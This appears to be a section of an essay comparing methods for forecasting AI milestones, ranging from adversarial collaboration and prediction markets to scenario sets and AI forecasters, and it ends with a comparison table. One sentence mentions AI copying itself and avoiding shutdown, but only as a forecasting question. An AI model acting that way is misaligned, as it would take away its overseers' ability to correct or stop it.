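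In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on evidence that would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

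The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

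Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that is better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed human ability, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When required to name a date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave a median of 2450.

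Some of the disagreement was about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the institute's post suggested that the concerned group had little choice, because anyone who expects a break with history has to argue for it, while a sceptic can rely on the historical record.

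The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. They expected questions about many familiar AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects to close less of it. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, which is another way one finding could be counted many times.

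Participants in adversarial collaborations often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and the answer was complicated for the remaining 41% or so.

The method looks more promising for forecasting near milestones than for forecasting extinction. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August dates for the Automated Coder were just over two years apart, and new measurements of the kind they disagreed over come out every few months. They could agree in advance which results would change each of their forecasts, and by how much. The method would be less useful where people disagree about how far to trust long arguments or how fast the world usually changes, because no benchmark score can resolve those disagreements.

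### Surveys, panels and markets

The quickest way to get a probability is to ask many people and average their answers. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, as it did for the British intelligence analysts who had to identify a detainee's tribe, but it can't cancel a mistake that most people share. In AI forecasting, the shared mistake has usually been to expect slower progress than actually occurred.

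In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute convened 169 people for a tournament on extreme risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had been settled, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. But both had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had done so most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

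Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following 18 months. He compared outcomes with forecasts by several groups and with his own, some of which he made for the forecasting panel LEAP.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
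| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

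Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

Todd blames his early misses on two assumptions. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. An evidence record is meant for assumptions like these, which someone could have written down and questioned beforehand, though Todd identified them in hindsight.

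His scoring also overstates how many separate mistakes people made, because one surprise about AI's mathematical ability affects every question about mathematics. Some crowds have done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey that forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The survey's median for FrontierMath was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, so the choice of crowd matters a great deal.

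Prediction markets replace the average with a price. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens. If it trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the probability at about 30%. Anyone with contrary evidence can profit by trading on it, so the price can change before the next quarterly review. However, a drop from 30 cents to 20 doesn't show which assumption traders now doubt.

Distant milestones cause two further problems. Traders have to lock up their money, and at 4% interest a guaranteed dollar in four years is worth 85 cents today, so prices can be too low unless the platform pays interest. Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. That would be very hard for the Automated Coder, because its definition depends on a hypothetical choice. Traders would need a substitute that is easier to observe, and the price would then apply to the substitute rather than to the Automated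 Coder itself.

### Asking a crowd about assumptions

Crowd forecasts are more useful to a forecaster who keeps a record when the crowd answers conditional questions, such as how likely a milestone is if a certain finding appears. METR tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, and METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports the answers of eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

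The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked what they would think if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected it.

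The convergence applies only if AI passes the month-long test, and medians from such small groups can easily shift. The groups also disagreed about what would follow. Superforecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance to each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap. One reason, based on the written explanations, is that experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters were split on this. A panel that first recorded how each member understood the question might have found this difference before anyone gave a number.

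### Models with sensitivity analysis

A quantitative model has to state many of its assumptions, because it won't run without a value for every parameter. Sensitivity analysis then changes those values to see how much each affects the result. This can be done one value at a time, as in the August record, but a fuller analysis varies all of them together and works out how much of the variation in the date comes from each.

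Kokotajlo's uplift formula has few enough inputs to show how much each one contributes to the uncertainty in a forecast. Suppose today's uplift is equally likely to be 1.5x or 3x, the doubling time 3.5 or 6.9 months, and the uplift at the milestone 20x or 32x. The eight combinations put the milestone 11 to 41 months after August 2026. The doubling time accounts for about 65% of the variance, today's uplift for 29% and the threshold for 4%, and interactions between them account for the rest. A forecaster with a week for research should therefore spend most of it on the doubling time.

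Forecasters can't calculate these shares from an evidence record, but the model doesn't show why 3.5 and 6.9 months are sensible values. If the range for one input is too narrow, the analysis will make that input look unimportant. Sensitivity analysis also covers only what the modeller made adjustable. A formula with a fixed doubling time won't show that growth might speed up, or that no uplift is high enough to replace a company's engineers.

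A good track record would make up for some of this, but Sarma and colleagues think the influential models still need independent sensitivity analyses and systematic comparison with actual outcomes. The AI Futures Project's August model shows the need for such checks, because it nearly ruled out the speedup that METR's report implied in November.

### Scenario sets

Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends using sets of scenarios to complement forecasting, arguing that neither expertise nor forecasting techniques have produced reliable predictions about AI. Scenario planners usually look for policies that would work tolerably well in several quite different futures.

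The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published an unusually full account of how it built its scenarios. It began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no statement, for example that AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. These statements have 512 possible combinations. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

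Because the centre published its rules, readers can challenge them. For example, it ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI could automate AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as so urgent. A reader who doubts that can see exactly which futures the rule excluded. Readers can also find inconsistencies. The centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in its list of factors, but it describes the lead as at least a year when explaining why it rejected one combination.

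The scenarios' numbers need the same scrutiny. The centre assumed that the computation used in the largest training run would at first grow 2.5-fold a year in its slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in its fastest, and that growth would then slow. Even the fastest rate is below the four- to sixfold trend that Sarma and colleagues reported, though a reader might expect such a wide-ranging set to include a scenario in which that trend simply continues.

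The centre chose not to assign likelihoods, and it left out some combinations for reasons other than low probability. For example, it omitted powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses on a large scale, because misuse was more relevant to policymakers. The number of scenarios in which something happens therefore doesn't indicate how probable it is. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties into five stories and assumes no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can use the stories to test policies.

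Scenario sets for an AI milestone are best at covering background conditions such as wars, recessions and treaties, which many forecasts assume will not occur. However, they go out of date quickly. The centre's team worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and found that even one or two months could change projected trajectories substantially.

### Scenario scrutiny and premortems

A forecaster can also use a story to look for flaws in a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether any government or company is failing to act in its own interests for no stated reason. When the group tried this on its own plan, it found a contradiction. The United States and China were supposed to agree to a pause early in the story,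 before much of the technology to check for cheating existed. The group added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology.

The same exercise can test a forecast date. Suppose someone expects the Automated Coder in May 2028 and also assumes that nobody slows development. To write the story, they would have to explain why no government intervenes while AI takes over more and more of the work at leading companies. They might find a good explanation, or they might discover that the two assumptions don't fit together. That conflict could be easy to miss in a record that lists the assumptions in separate rows.

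The AI Futures Project acknowledges that readers can't tell which details a story's conclusions depend on or how confident the writer is in each, and that writing a story can make its author too confident in it. One commenter objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs. The group accepts that this can happen, but wants writers to explain why whenever someone in the story acts against their own interests.

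A premortem is shorter than this practice and starts by assuming failure. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it for project teams, whose members imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. A forecaster who expected the Automated Coder in 2028 would imagine reaching 2032 without it and explain what went wrong. Because that exercise alone would bring out only reasons for delay, the forecaster would also imagine that the Automated Coder had arrived in early 2027 and explain why.

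The support for premortems in forecasting is mostly indirect. They make people write down reasons why they might be wrong, which reduced overconfidence in Koriat and colleagues' experiment. But explaining failure for an hour could make it seem too likely. It is safer to use a premortem to find assumptions missing from the record and to set the probabilities separately.

### Language models as forecasters and checkers

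AI systems now forecast well enough to help with all of this. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI forecasters had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

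AI forecasting systems often have procedures that resemble parts of an evidence record. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes these systems as ordinary language models inside a program that leads them through a long research process. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some developers have models from different companies investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer. But a tournament scores the whole system, so these results don't isolate the effect of listing reasons for and against before forecasting, nor do they test an evidence record.

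AI forecasters would make such a test much easier. Developers can give a system only the information available on some past date, change its instructions, and see how its forecasts change. Researchers could run the same system twice on several hundred old questions, once with an evidence record for each assumption and once with the same amount of computation but no record, and compare the scores. The model's training data would have to end before the events, or it might already contain the answers. Even a clear result might not apply to people, who forget things and defend their earlier opinions in ways that a freshly started model doesn't.

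For now, the strongest case for language models is as research assistants. Telling the Future, whose author works with a company that makes AI forecasters, describes an AI forecaster that read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Such a system could monitor every signpost in a record and look up the original source of every finding. It would still need supervision, since AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, are too confident or miss connections. Adding more forecasters doesn't necessarily help either. When Wilson combined all 274 AI forecasters instead of the best ten, the team fell 12 points behind the professionals.

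### Which methods combine well

A record works well with a crowd because it supplies questions for the crowd to assign probabilities to. The forecaster turns the signposts for the load-bearing assumptions into questions with clear rules, and asks a panel how likely each signpost is to appear and how its appearance would change the chance of the milestone. The forecaster then calculates the value of information for each signpost to see which ones deserve the most attention.

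The panel's answers should also be consistent with each other. In the earlier example, the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 was 70% with the signpost and 20% without it. If the panel thinks the signpost is 60% likely, its overall forecast should be 50%, falling to 35% if it thinks the signpost is only 30% likely. If it still gives 50% in the second case, either the panel is being inconsistent or its members are imagining some other route to the milestone, which should be recorded.

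Models can be used after crowd forecasting. A panel could estimate next year's doubling time, which people can check within a year, and a model could then convert that estimate into a date. Premortems and scenario scrutiny are most useful earlier, while forecasters are still listing their assumptions. Adversarial collaboration takes so much time that it is probably worth using only when forecasters disagree about an assumption that strongly affects the forecast, such as whether successive doublings get easier or harder.

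Before combining methods, a forecaster should also check whether the same people contributed to them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson were among the 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, and the centre used AI 2027's projections as an upper limit on computation. A resemblance between the centre's fastest scenario and AI 2027 would therefore provide little independent confirmation.

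| Method | What it does with assumptions | What it needs | Evidence that it works | Where it fails for AI milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence record | Lists each one with the findings for and against it | One careful team and regular updates | Indirect, from experiments on parts of the practice | Gives no probability, and can miss hidden assumptions |
| Conditional tree | Turns them into events that would change the forecast | Many interviews and people to rate the questions | Questions for 2030 were nine times as informative, by eight people's ratings | People may misjudge how they would react to news |
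| Adversarial collaboration | Finds the ones that divide people | Weeks of work by both sides | Explained a disagreement but hardly reduced it | Can't settle differences in worldview |
| Survey or panel | Leaves them unstated unless it asks | Willing participants and clear questions | Mixed, with some close forecasts for 2025 | Most groups have underestimated AI progress |
| Prediction market | Hides them in a price | Active traders and an event that someone can verify | Little for distant AI milestones | Hypothetical definitions and money locked up for years |
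| Model with sensitivity analysis | Turns them into parameters and ranks their effects | Measurements and a plausible range for each parameter | Some inputs did well, but one model nearly ruled out the speedup of November 2026 | Can't test what its structure leaves out |
| Scenario set | States them and varies them | Months of work and outside experts | Meant for testing policies, not for predicting | Gives no probabilities and dates quickly |
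| Scenario scrutiny | Checks whether they fit together | A writer and critical readers | The AI Futures Project found a flaw in its own plan | Vivid details can seem too likely |
| Premortem | Brings out missing ones | One meeting | Indirect, from experiments on listing reasons | May make failure seem too likely |
| Language models | Can look for evidence on each one and watch signposts | Computation, access to sources and supervision | Level with skilled humans on short-term questions | Unproven on distant milestones |
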